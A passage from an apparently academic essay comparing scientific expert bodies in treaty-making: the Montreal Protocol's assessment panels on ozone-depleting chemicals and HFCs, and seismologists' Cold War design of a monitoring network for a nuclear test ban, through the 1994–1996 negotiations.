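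The Community's delegate said in April that it had reconsidered its position since February, and he credited Lang's draft article rather than the Würzburg results. Haas also gives an institutional reason for the Community's later movement. A small committee of past, present and future chairs prepared its positions, and when Britain, a reluctant member, rotated off, that committee could support stricter controls. Britain could still block a decision in the full committee.

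Other explanations start with American law and the interests of producers. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate substances it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere, and environmentalists had sued to make it decide whether to do so. Two Senate bills in 1987 would have imposed controls at home and restricted imports from countries without them. When Senator John Chafee asked at a hearing whether the bills had helped in the negotiations, Benedick said yes. American producers had good reason to prefer a treaty to national rules, because a treaty would also bind their foreign competitors.

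Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that ozone depletion was suited to a technological solution, which gave companies a central role. He accepts that regulation pushed firms to innovate but thinks state-centred accounts leave out firms' own power over technology. Companies also had access to officials. The British chemical company ICI sat as an observer on the government's ozone research group, according to a minister's answer in the records of the UK Parliament (1987).

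These explanations weaken Haas's argument less than they first appear to. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to act on a scientific judgement, so the law could have no effect until experts supplied one. DuPont's willingness to accept international limits in 1986 is part of what Haas set out to explain. The American industry's lobby had asked for a limit on growth, so its interests do not explain a cut of 50 per cent.

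Litfin (1994), in *Ozone discourses*, makes a more direct challenge by arguing that the scientific findings were compatible with several policies. She emphasises "knowledge brokers", people who selected and framed the findings for policymakers. According to a review of her book, India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, she holds that knowledge and power shape each other and that competition between bodies of knowledge was critical to the negotiations. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, similarly draws attention to scientists who campaigned openly for controls.

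The Würzburg results fit Litfin's argument well. A European official could have quoted the figure of less than 2 per cent to argue that a freeze was enough, while an American could have quoted the 6 to 10 per cent from another option to demand deep cuts. The experts called the choice of scenario the largest single uncertainty, and the EPA had written the scenarios. The National Academy's estimate was highest in 1979, when governments were far from agreeing on cuts, and much lower when they negotiated the protocol. This timing also counts against the simple explanation that better knowledge led to stronger rules.

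Haas can reply that brokers needed scientific findings to frame. Without the ozone depletion potentials and the comparison of models, the EPA would have had only its own analysis, which other governments had already declined to rely on. His epistemic community also included officials who acted as brokers. But the more brokers he includes, the less his explanation differs from Litfin's. The remaining difference is whether shared scientific beliefs limited what brokers could plausibly claim. They apparently did so for the list of chemicals, but left brokers a great deal of room to argue over the 50 per cent cut.

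Litfin also stresses the Antarctic ozone hole. In May 1985, two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this. Scientists still disagreed about the cause, so negotiators could not use the hole as evidence against CFCs, and the Geneva group's conclusions do not mention it. But the hole could still have made predictions of a small loss less reassuring, because the models had missed a large one. The Würzburg experts advised governments to provide for a quick response to "unexpected and unexplained changes" in the atmosphere.

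It is hard to prove that the Antarctic ozone hole affected the mood of the negotiations, and the hole had been public knowledge for nearly two years before the European Community offered to cut CFCs. Most of the evidence that chlorine caused the hole came from research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987. Governments had already adopted the protocol when the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told Congress that October that there was no longer reason to doubt chlorine's role.

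## Assessment panels written into the ozone treaty, 1987–2026

The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 knew its numbers would go out of date, because the scientists who supplied some of them had called them provisional. Article 6 therefore requires experts to be reconvened at regular intervals, and Article 2(9) lets the member states change the numbers quickly. Within five years the parties had replaced a 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out. UNEP's former director Mostafa Tolba later called the protocol a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to *Climate action whose time is here* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

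### The two clauses

Article 6 of the consolidated text in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* obliges the parties to assess their control measures in 1990 and "at least every four years thereafter". At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts in science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and the panels have a year to report. The parties choose the panels' members and topics, and they need not accept the conclusions.

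Article 2(9) lets the parties use an assessment to change the ozone depletion potentials in the annexes, or the size and timing of cuts in chemicals already on the list. Such a change, which the protocol calls an adjustment, binds every party, normally six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1997 the parties made both kinds of change at one meeting. The adjustments took effect for every party on 4 June 1998 (Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting*, 1997). The amendment took effect in November 1999, only for the countries that had ratified it.

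For either change, the parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority. Under the 1987 text, the countries voting for an adjustment also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. Industrial countries used most of the world's CFCs, so a few of them could have blocked any adjustment. The London amendment of 1990 replaced that requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

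The parties have never voted. When they disagreed over a committee's membership in 2026, a vote would have been the first in the protocol's history, according to *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers UN environmental talks. The voting rule may still influence the bargaining, because a government that could lose a vote has a reason to settle. The protocol has no equivalent of the whaling convention's objection procedure, so a country that dislikes an adjustment must either comply or leave the protocol.

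### From the Antarctic flights to a phase-out

The research aircraft that flew into the Antarctic ozone hole in 1987 measured ozone and chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine destroys ozone. Inside the hole, chlorine monoxide rose to more than a hundred times its normal level, and ozone fell in the same places. Some scientists' earlier suggestion that winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below could not explain why the two gases changed together.

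The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA organised with other agencies, then asked whether ozone was also falling elsewhere. It rechecked the records of ground stations, corrected satellite readings that had drifted as the instruments aged, and allowed for natural cycles. In March 1988 it reported that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent from 1969 to 1986, and by more in winter. DuPont announced less than two weeks later that it would stop making CFCs. A year later the European Community and the United States both backed ending production by 2000.

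Neither the flight team nor the Trends Panel was a treaty body. The first panels under Article 6 reported later in 1989, after the main producers had accepted a phase-out, so their reports cannot explain that decision. They had more influence on the extent of the phase-out. The science panel concluded that the Antarctic hole would remain unless emissions of CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform all ended. The 1987 text had left out the last two. The technology panel thought industry could cut the five listed CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. In London in 1990, the parties set the limit for those five at zero for 2000 and added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs to the treaty.

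The London text, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium, also required the parties to review the CFC schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. By then the 1991 assessment had found that ozone over the middle latitudes was falling in spring and summer too, when people spend more time in the sun. At Copenhagen in 1992 the parties brought most of the dates forward and added methyl bromide, hydrobromofluorocarbons and HCFCs to the treaty. Industry was adopting HCFCs as less harmful substitutes for CFCs.

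The table gives the main limits for developed countries as a share of each country's baseline. Developing countries had later dates. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) contains the protocol as it stood after Copenhagen.

| Chemicals | Montreal 1987 | London 1990 | Copenhagen 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original CFCs | 100% from 1989, 80% from 1993, 50% from 1998 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
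| Halons | 100% from 1992 | 50% from 1995, zero from 2000 | zero from 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | not listed | 15% from 1995, zero from 2000 | 15% from 1995, zero from 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | not listed | 100% from 1993, 70% from 1995, 30% from 2000, zero from 2005 | 50% from 1994, zero from 1996 |
| HCFCs | not listed | no limit | cap from 1996, zero from 2030 |
| Methyl bromide | not listed | not listed | 100% from 1995 |

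The parties could also correct a scientific value. In 1995 they lowered methyl bromide's ozone depletion potential with a single line, quoted in *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*: for "0.7" substitute "0.6". This change was probably easy to accept because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its annex. The new figure lowered each country's baseline and current use by the same proportion, so it did not require any country to use less.

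### Why the panels include engineers

The parties started with four panels and soon merged the technology and economics panels, leaving three. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops, ecosystems and materials. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers the uses of the controlled chemicals and their substitutes.

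The technology panel relies on more than 150 volunteers, most of them on committees for particular uses such as foams, refrigeration and fire suppression. Many come from industry. Atmospheric chemists can calculate how much ozone an earlier deadline would save, but they are less likely than an electronics engineer to know whether a factory can clean circuit boards without CFC-113. Companies that had developed substitutes also had a reason to take part, since they stood to gain if the panel reported that the substitutes worked. The panel told governments which uses could end and roughly when, so ministers no longer had to rely on a manufacturer's word that a deadline was impossible.

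Fire extinguishers already held large amounts of halons, and the halon committee advised that users could recycle this stock for purposes that had no substitute. The parties could therefore end new halon production in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production. The committee's successor still tracks the stock. In July 2026 it told governments that supplies of halon 1301 would run out around 2035, give or take four years, although aircraft designs now in production will depend on it for at least 50 years.

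Once a limit reaches zero, a government can ask for an exemption. The panel reviews the request and recommends an amount, and the parties decide. The parties allowed CFCs in asthma inhalers this way for years while companies tested other propellants.

### Conflicts of interest and methyl bromide

Methyl bromide was the most severe test of the objection that people who earn their living from a chemical should not judge whether the world still needs it. Farmers inject the gas into soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and exporters use it to kill pests in grain and timber. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop using it in 2005, except for uses that the parties accepted as critical. They defined a use as critical if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market and no alternative was technically and economically feasible.

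The methyl bromide committee included people linked to producers and growers, as well as researchers developing alternatives. The growers' experts knew which treatments failed in which soils. But whether an alternative is "economically feasible" depends on how much extra cost a farmer can reasonably bear, and honest experts with different employers may well disagree about that.

The United States asked to use 39 per cent of its 1991 baseline in 2005. Governments could not agree on the request in 2003 and called an extraordinary meeting the following March. There they allowed 35 per cent, but limited new production to 30 per cent and told the United States to take the rest from stocks. They also ordered a review of the committee's working procedures, and in 2012 they adopted new conflict-of-interest guidelines that require members of the whole technology panel to disclose their interests.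 The American exemption shrank and ended after 2016. Yearly scrutiny kept it from becoming permanent, but this does not prove that the committee was impartial, since alternatives also improved and American growers had strong support from their own government throughout.

The protocol also exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment, the treatment of goods before they cross a border, so governments need no approval for it and face no limit. In 2026 the committee reported that countries had phased out 62,000 tonnes of other uses, but that the gas had stopped declining in the atmosphere because quarantine and pre-shipment use continued. It also said that effective and safer alternatives existed. Over the last decade New Zealand and China had sharply reduced their use, while India and Pakistan had increased theirs considerably. The committee, which included industry members, was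 thus telling governments that they could do more, and the main obstacle was the treaty's exemption.

Panel members can also have an interest in the panel itself. When governments asked for options to reorganise the technology panel, it asked its own committees whether they should change. When the United States questioned the panel about this in July 2026, it admitted that the answers might have been biased as a result, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

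### Warming potentials in the Kigali Amendment

HFCs replaced many of the earlier chemicals because they contain no chlorine or bromine and do not harm the ozone layer. They are, however, powerful greenhouse gases. Governments that wanted to limit them under the protocol could not use an adjustment, because HFCs were not on its list of controlled substances. Nor could they base limits on ozone depletion potentials, because HFCs have a potential of zero.

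By 2016, the North American countries, India, the European Union and a group of island states had put forward four proposals for an amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) set them side by side, article by article. The parties adopted a compromise in Kigali, Rwanda, that October. Developed countries are to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries are to cut them by 80 per cent by 2045. A smaller group, which includes India and several Gulf states, is to cut them by 85 per cent by 2047.

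The new Annex F gives each of 18 HFCs a global warming potential, the warming that a given mass causes over 100 years relative to the same mass of carbon dioxide. These numbers work like the ozone weights of 1987. A tonne of HFC-134a counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide and a tonne of HFC-152a as 124, so a spray-can maker that switches from the first to the second cuts its count by 91 per cent without making fewer cans. The amendment also lets the parties update the warming potentials by adjustment.

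Atmospheric scientists had measured the warming effect of HFCs, but the Kigali Amendment's different timetables came from bargaining over money, growth and air conditioning in hot countries. By July 2026, 173 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### Emissions that nobody had reported

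The treaty depends on governments to report their own production and consumption honestly. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues found evidence that some of the reported figures were wrong. CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected, given that countries had reported almost no production for years. The team calculated that emissions after 2012 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade, a rise of roughly a quarter. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

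Scientists needed measurements from nearby to find the source. Stations in South Korea and Japan detected polluted air from the Chinese mainland, and in 2019 a second team traced 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Much of the rest remained unexplained because few stations covered other industrial regions. The increase was still on governments' agenda when they met in November 2019, according to *Global nations commit to protect climate and ozone layer* (Shrestha, 2019).

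The parties left the protocol unchanged and asked the science and technology panels to investigate. China inspected factories and prosecuted illegal producers. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. This quick drop suggests that the rules were adequate and the problem was enforcement, although the illegal production had gone on for several years before outsiders could show it.

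The panels have since found a similar gap for HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making HCFC-22. Emissions estimated from atmospheric measurements are well above those that countries report. *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by EIA, which campaigns for stronger controls, accepts that emissions have fallen but argues that the gap raises doubts about compliance. In November 2025 the parties asked the panels for further analysis and continued to evaluate sites for new monitoring stations.

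Governments could not agree on feedstocks, the ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. The protocol does not limit them because governments expected only about 0.5 per cent to leak and production to decline. A study in *Nature Communications* in April 2026 found that feedstock use instead grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 per cent leaks. The study estimated that these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The 2025 meeting had already put off a decision, Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported.

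### The assessment and decisions of 2026

The final author meeting for the newest scientific assessment took place in Geneva in July 2026. The executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Besides ozone and the listed chemicals, the assessment covers proposals to cool the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere. These injections could affect ozone, but the protocol does not regulate them.

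Governments still control much of what the panels study. In July 2026 Lesotho asked for an assessment of nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the protocol. Farm fertiliser is a major source of the gas, so controlling it would extend the treaty well beyond the chemical industry. Lesotho withdrew the request at the same meeting but said it might make it again.

The November 2026 meeting in Kigali was mainly about money. The protocol's Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in London in 1990, pays developing countries' extra costs of compliance, and the technology panel estimates how much it needs. The panel's latest range for 2027–2029 was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion (allAfrica, *Rwanda*, 2026). The parties agreed on $695 million (VietnamPlus, *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2*, 2026), little more than half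 of the lowest estimate.

Donors had given technical reasons for wanting a smaller sum. In July the United States called the panel's scenarios "maximalist", and several donors wanted the panel to use countries' actual consumption instead of the maximum the treaty allows. New Zealand complained that earlier overestimates had left a large unspent balance. China, Indonesia and other developing countries wanted the fund to match the needs the panel had identified.

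## Seismologists design a monitoring network, 1958–1993

Seismologists, who study earthquakes and other ground vibrations, spent much of the Cold War designing a network to monitor a complete ban on nuclear test explosions. No such treaty existed yet, whereas the ozone panels advise governments under a treaty already in force. In 1958 experts from East and West agreed on a design in about seven weeks, but new data cast doubt on their figures within months. A standing group that began work in 1976 produced the design that became the basis of the seismic network in the 1996 test-ban treaty.

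### The Conference of Experts

By the mid-1950s, many people wanted an end to nuclear tests because of radioactive fallout. In September 1957 the United States carried out RAINIER, an explosion in Nevada that was the first underground test to contain all its radioactive products. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of chemical explosive. When a deep test releases nothing into the air, distant monitors have to rely on the vibrations it sends through the earth.

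President Eisenhower proposed technical talks in April 1958. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first refused because he considered a test ban a political matter. Richards and Zavales explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996) that the two governments then agreed to the talks for different reasons. The Soviet Union expected the talks to be a formality on the way to a treaty, while the United States wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, but the State Department sent only three junior observers. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a single Western team of Americans, Britons, French and Canadians faced separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

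The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They soon agreed that instruments could detect tests in the air and the sea. For contained underground tests they had data from only one nuclear explosion, RAINIER, and they considered three sizes of network:

- The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts, spaced to detect tests in the atmosphere. It thought existing earthquake stations could deal with underground tests.
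- Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to detect and identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kiloton or more.
- The British delegation suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. It expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.

The conference recommended a system close to the British one, with posts between 1,000 and more than 3,500 km apart, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. The number of posts depended on the smallest explosion the network had to identify, and the experts could not determine that size from seismology. They chose a figure between the two superpowers' positions, so they were partly bargaining for their governments.

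Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 10 per cent of events. The Soviet experts expected about 20 such events a year and the Americans about 100. The conference also left open who would order a visit. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

Eisenhower announced that the United States was ready to negotiate "on the basis of the experts' report", and talks opened on 31 October. Several weeks later the Soviet Union introduced a draft treaty of five short articles that relied on the experts' network to verify compliance. The Western governments rejected the draft, partly because it created no control organisation or sanctions.

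### How a network finds and identifies an explosion

Explosions and earthquakes both send several kinds of wave through the ground. The fastest is the P wave, which squeezes and stretches rock much as sound does air. Seismologists can work out where a P wave started by comparing its arrival times at several stations.

One station can estimate the distance to a seismic source from the gap between the P wave and the slower S wave, much as people judge how far away a storm is by the delay between lightning and thunder. If P waves travel at 8 km a second and S waves at 4.5, a gap of 97 seconds means the source is about 1,000 km away. A seismic array, a group of seismometers whose recordings scientists combine, can also show the direction, because the wave reaches each instrument at a slightly different moment. A computer shifts the recordings to line them up and adds them together, which strengthens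 the signal and cancels out much of the background noise.

Analysts also have to decide which waves recorded at different stations came from the same event. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as RAINIER's. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no station more than 400 km away had detected RAINIER. After scientists protested, it changed the distance to 3,700 km based on a recording in Alaska, but that recording contained many similar signals from the same 24 hours.

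Magnitude measures how strongly seismic waves move the ground, corrected for distance. The scale is logarithmic, so a movement ten times as large adds one unit. Seismologists convert magnitude into yield with a formula based on past explosions. The right formula depends on the rock around the bomb and along the path of the waves.

An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move upwards at every station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, and the ground first moves up in some places and down in others. In 1958 the experts accepted only this difference as a way to tell the two apart. But noise can hide a weak first movement, and the Western experts pointed out that, at most stations, switching a few wires would reverse the recorded direction. They therefore refused to rely on stations run by a suspected country. Depth is another clue, because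 nobody can place a bomb 60 km underground. Seismologists later learned to compare P waves with the slower waves that travel along the surface. When the P waves are the same size, an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake.

### New data and the "big hole"

In October 1958 the United States carried out eight more underground explosions, but only two produced enough seismic data to check the Geneva figures. American seismologists concluded that a given yield produced a smaller magnitude than they had thought. A 5-kiloton test would therefore resemble smaller earthquakes, which are much more common than large ones. In January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the network would identify 90 per cent of events only if they were about 20 kilotons or larger. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, estimated that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a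 year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

The Soviet delegation refused to consider the new data because the instruments differed from those the experts had specified. It later made a better objection, pointing out that the Americans had lowered the average magnitude by including readings from stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km away, where the earth's structure weakens P waves.

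Romney's estimate was far too high. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew that the Soviet Union and China had about zero such earthquakes a year. Romney had counted 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more worldwide, whereas the modern figure is about 7,500. He had also underestimated what a network could detect, and his formula for yield did not suit Soviet rock. The table applies his formula and two later ones, with *m* for magnitude and *Y* for yield in kilotons.

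| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 | Magnitude of a 5-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| Early American estimate: *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y* | 19 kilotons | 4.4 |
| Nevada, published 1981: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* | 11 kilotons | 4.5 |
| Main Soviet test site, published 1992: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* | 2.5 kilotons | 5.0 |

A 5-kiloton test at the main Soviet site would therefore have been much easier to detect than American officials assumed. The same difference later made Soviet tests look larger than they were, and some Americans suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking a 150-kiloton limit agreed in 1974. In 1988 each country exploded a bomb of similar yield while the other took measurements at the site. A seismic array in Norway recorded the American explosion at magnitude 5.1 and the Soviet one at 6.9, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna.

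Early in 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raised a different problem. If a bomb went off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently. Latter calculated that this could make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker, lowering the magnitude by about 2.5. The physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, helped present the idea to the Soviet delegation later that year. He recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole".

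The Soviet experts eventually accepted the theory but doubted that anyone could use it. Small experiments with chemical explosives supported the principle, although the American ones suggested a factor below 300. A US government panel thought that a cavity could probably make a bomb look like one with a tenth of its yield. But a large cavity was hard to dig. In 1962 an American project planned one for a 100-ton explosion, at a cost of $3.2 million and a year's work. By 1965 the project had spent more than that and had not begun construction. A government that wanted to cheat would also have had to keep the digging secret. Even so, nobody could now estimate the smallest test the network would detect without assuming how hard a government would try to hide it.

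### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Governments tried to negotiate a compromise despite these doubts. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, with about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, on condition that all three governments also suspended smaller tests. It did not accept an inspection quota, but later offered three inspections a year. By early 1963 the United States wanted eight to ten and the Soviet Union would allow two or three.

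New research gave both sides arguments. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device in New Mexico at a depth of about 350 metres. The signals were stronger than those from a 5-kiloton test in Nevada, which made detection look easier. But seismologists calculated a depth of about 130 km, which would have made the explosion look like an earthquake. On the other hand, better records showed that the Soviet Union had only about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than the 100 estimated earlier.

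In July 1963 Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and governments signed a treaty on those terms within weeks. The treaty contains no monitoring system, because each side expected to detect such tests from outside the other's territory. Richards and Zavales think the general belief that seismology was inadequate did much to prevent a complete ban. But seismologists could estimate only how many unidentified events would occur. The number that inspectors had to visit depended on how much risk a government would accept and on Soviet fears of espionage. President Kennedy also needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and he probably could not have won them for a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections.

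By the late 1960s seismologists had the monitoring capability the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. By then governments had moved their tests underground, where they carried out more than 1,500 in the three decades after the early talks failed.

### A standing group of experts

The American government responded to the doubts about monitoring by paying for research. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national funds. By 1970, Ringdal and colleagues report, the Defense Department's monitoring programme had spent about $450 million. The programme set up 125 standard stations in more than 60 countries and paid for a large seismic array in Norway. The Norwegian institute NORSAR, where Ringdal and both colleagues worked, developed around that array.

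Experts also met occasionally at the disarmament conference in Geneva. In *The GSE Story*, Console (2025) describes a July 1973 meeting that he attended for Italy. Afterwards two young researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such sessions would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a group that worked continuously, with a clear mandate from governments and a consistent agenda. Sweden proposed one in 1976, and the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July.

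The group had to specify an international monitoring system. This meant choosing from existing and planned stations, and working out how to send the data, how centres should process them and what this would cost. The mandate did not cover whether the system would be good enough to verify a ban, or whether governments should have one. In 1958 the experts had proposed a threshold, which implied a view of how much undetected testing governments could tolerate. The new group could describe what a network would do and leave that judgement to others.

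Dahlman (2013) recalls in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* that governments also restricted the group to seismology "for political reasons". The group therefore did not design networks to detect radioactive particles or sound waves in the sea. Its work also did not commit any government to negotiate, which presumably made it easier for reluctant governments to take part.

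Romania was the only member of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to attend the first session, in August 1976. Within a year the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and East Germany had sent experts too. They worked with Americans, Britons, West Germans and Japanese, and with experts from countries outside both blocs, including India, Egypt and Nigeria. Norway and Australia, which did not belong to the conference, took part by invitation. Chinese experts had joined by 1986.

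The group met for four weeks a year. Experts wrote papers alone or in small teams, and the group's scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, combined them into reports. Like the conference it served, the group worked by consensus, so one determined delegation could delay a proposal for years. The advantage was that the American and Soviet experts had both accepted whatever the reports recommended.

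### Summary measurements or full recordings

The group's first report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than 50 stations that would send data to several international centres over the world weather service's telecommunications system. It divided the data into two kinds:

- Level I data are summary measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, amplitude and dominant frequency. Every station would send them routinely.
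- Level II data are mainly waveforms, the recordings of how the ground moved. The centres would request them only for events of particular interest.

In the 1970s, slow telex links were a good technical reason to limit the exchange of waveforms. Console gives their speed as 80 bits a second, at which a megabyte would take about 28 hours to send. But a centre that receives only Level I data has to trust the analyst who measured the signal, and that analyst may work for the country under suspicion. With the waveform, other scientists can repeat the measurements and look for evidence that the analyst missed.

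The Soviet Union and its allies wanted to proceed in small steps, but by 1985 they could no longer plausibly cite technical limits as the reason. A new Norwegian array, NORESS, had 25 seismometer sites within about 3 km and sent all its data by satellite to three centres in the United States without delay. The superpowers could have done the same, although many poorer countries could not.

In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador, Victor Israelyan, suggested that international centres receive and process digital waveforms. Ringdal and colleagues attribute the change to Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power the year before. They are probably right, since the Soviet government also began to report its nuclear tests the next day and to let its experts attend technical workshops outside Geneva. None of the group's findings explains the timing. But its members knew the technical problems well enough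 to use the offer, and in March 1989 they published a new design that included routine waveform exchange.

### The tests of 1984 and 1991

The group tested its designs by running temporary versions of the system, mostly with data from ordinary earthquakes.

| | First global test | Second global test |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October–14 December 1984 | 22 April–9 June 1991 |
| Stations | 75 in 37 countries | 60 in 34 countries |
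| Data | Level I | Levels I and II |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington area | the same three and Canberra |

The 1984 test showed that countries could exchange basic measurements, but also that they needed better and more uniform equipment. The test in 1991 was much more demanding. More than 100 people worked in the national data centres, and the stations reported about 65,000 signals. The group was frank about the faults in its progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991):

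- About a fifth of the signals arrived after the deadline.
- The centres could not match more than half of the signals to any event. About half of the countries' stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts and other small events. Africa and South America had few stations.
- All four centres received the same data, but only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins had been on all four centres' lists.
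- The final bulletins were due after seven days. Most were one or two days late, and a few were late by 15 days or more.
- Large earthquakes usually occur along the boundaries between the earth's plates, but the bulletins scattered many of them well away from those lines.

The report also acknowledged that the group had "not yet" addressed the identification of seismic sources, although its full title included the word "identify" and fifteen years had passed since its first session. Identification had caused the most trouble in 1958. The report linked it to each state's own monitoring of a ban, and there was some sense in leaving it to states, because identifying an event as a nuclear explosion means accusing a government of breaking the treaty.

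Having several centres was politically attractive because neither superpower would have to depend on results from the other's capital. In practice, the centres had to compare and merge their lists every day. Ringdal and colleagues write that the 1991 test confirmed that a future system should have only one centre. The group then planned a system with a single centre, about 50 primary stations that would send data continuously, and about 100 auxiliary stations that would send data on request. It began testing this design in 1995.

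A single centre needed a better way to match signals to events. The traditional method starts with a guess at an event's location and looks for signals that fit. In 1989 Ringdal and Tormod Kværna, also of NORSAR, proposed covering the map with a grid and continuously checking whether the signals at different stations fitted an event at any grid point. The planners adopted a global version of this method.

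NORSAR's *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1993) reports that the group also concluded from the 1991 test that arrays should be the backbone of a future network. NORSAR built and ran arrays, so it had reason to welcome this advice, but it also had evidence of how well they worked. In December 1988 two Norwegian arrays automatically detected a Soviet test of only 0.2 kilotons in Kazakhstan, about 4,000 km away. Ringdal and his co-authors knew of no other station outside the Soviet Union that did so. However, Norway is an unusually good place to record Soviet tests, and the arrays only detected the event and did not identify it as an explosion.

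### Why its leaders think the group succeeded

Dahlman, who became the group's chairman in 1983, attributes much of its success to its formal place under the disarmament conference. That gave it a link to a political body and made it easier for governments to send experts and pay for stations and tests. He also credits the group's long mandate and its freedom to choose its own leaders. It had only two chairmen in 20 years, whereas international bodies normally rotate the post. Ringdal and colleagues also stress that the experts could work independently under a clear mandate.

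Both accounts come from people judging their own work, and Dahlman was also arguing for a new international network of scientists on nuclear disarmament. His explanation is still plausible. The experts of 1958 had seven weeks and data from one underground nuclear explosion, and they could not test their network before governments began to argue over its performance. The later group could run a design, find out what went wrong and change it. But it also had far better instruments and computers, many of which the United States paid for, and Gorbachev's government ended the dispute over waveforms.

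## From the seismic design to the text of the test-ban treaty, 1994–1996

Governments began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in January 1994. The Group of Scientific Experts, whose seismologists had been designing and testing monitoring networks since 1976, prepared a third global trial during the talks, so negotiators could see a version of the network working before they adopted it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 follows the group's design closely. The experts had much less influence on the political disputes, and the outcome of one of those disputes has kept the treaty from entering into force for thirty years.

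### A rehearsal during the talks

The group's plan of August 1994, which Console describes, called for 58 primary or "alpha" stations and 93 auxiliary or "beta" ones. A central computer would use the alpha stations' data to make a first list of events, then retrieve short recordings from nearby beta stations to locate each event more accurately. National data centres would add "gamma" data from their own countries' networks. A single prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia, began full operation in January 1995 and replaced the four centres that had often disagreed in 1991.

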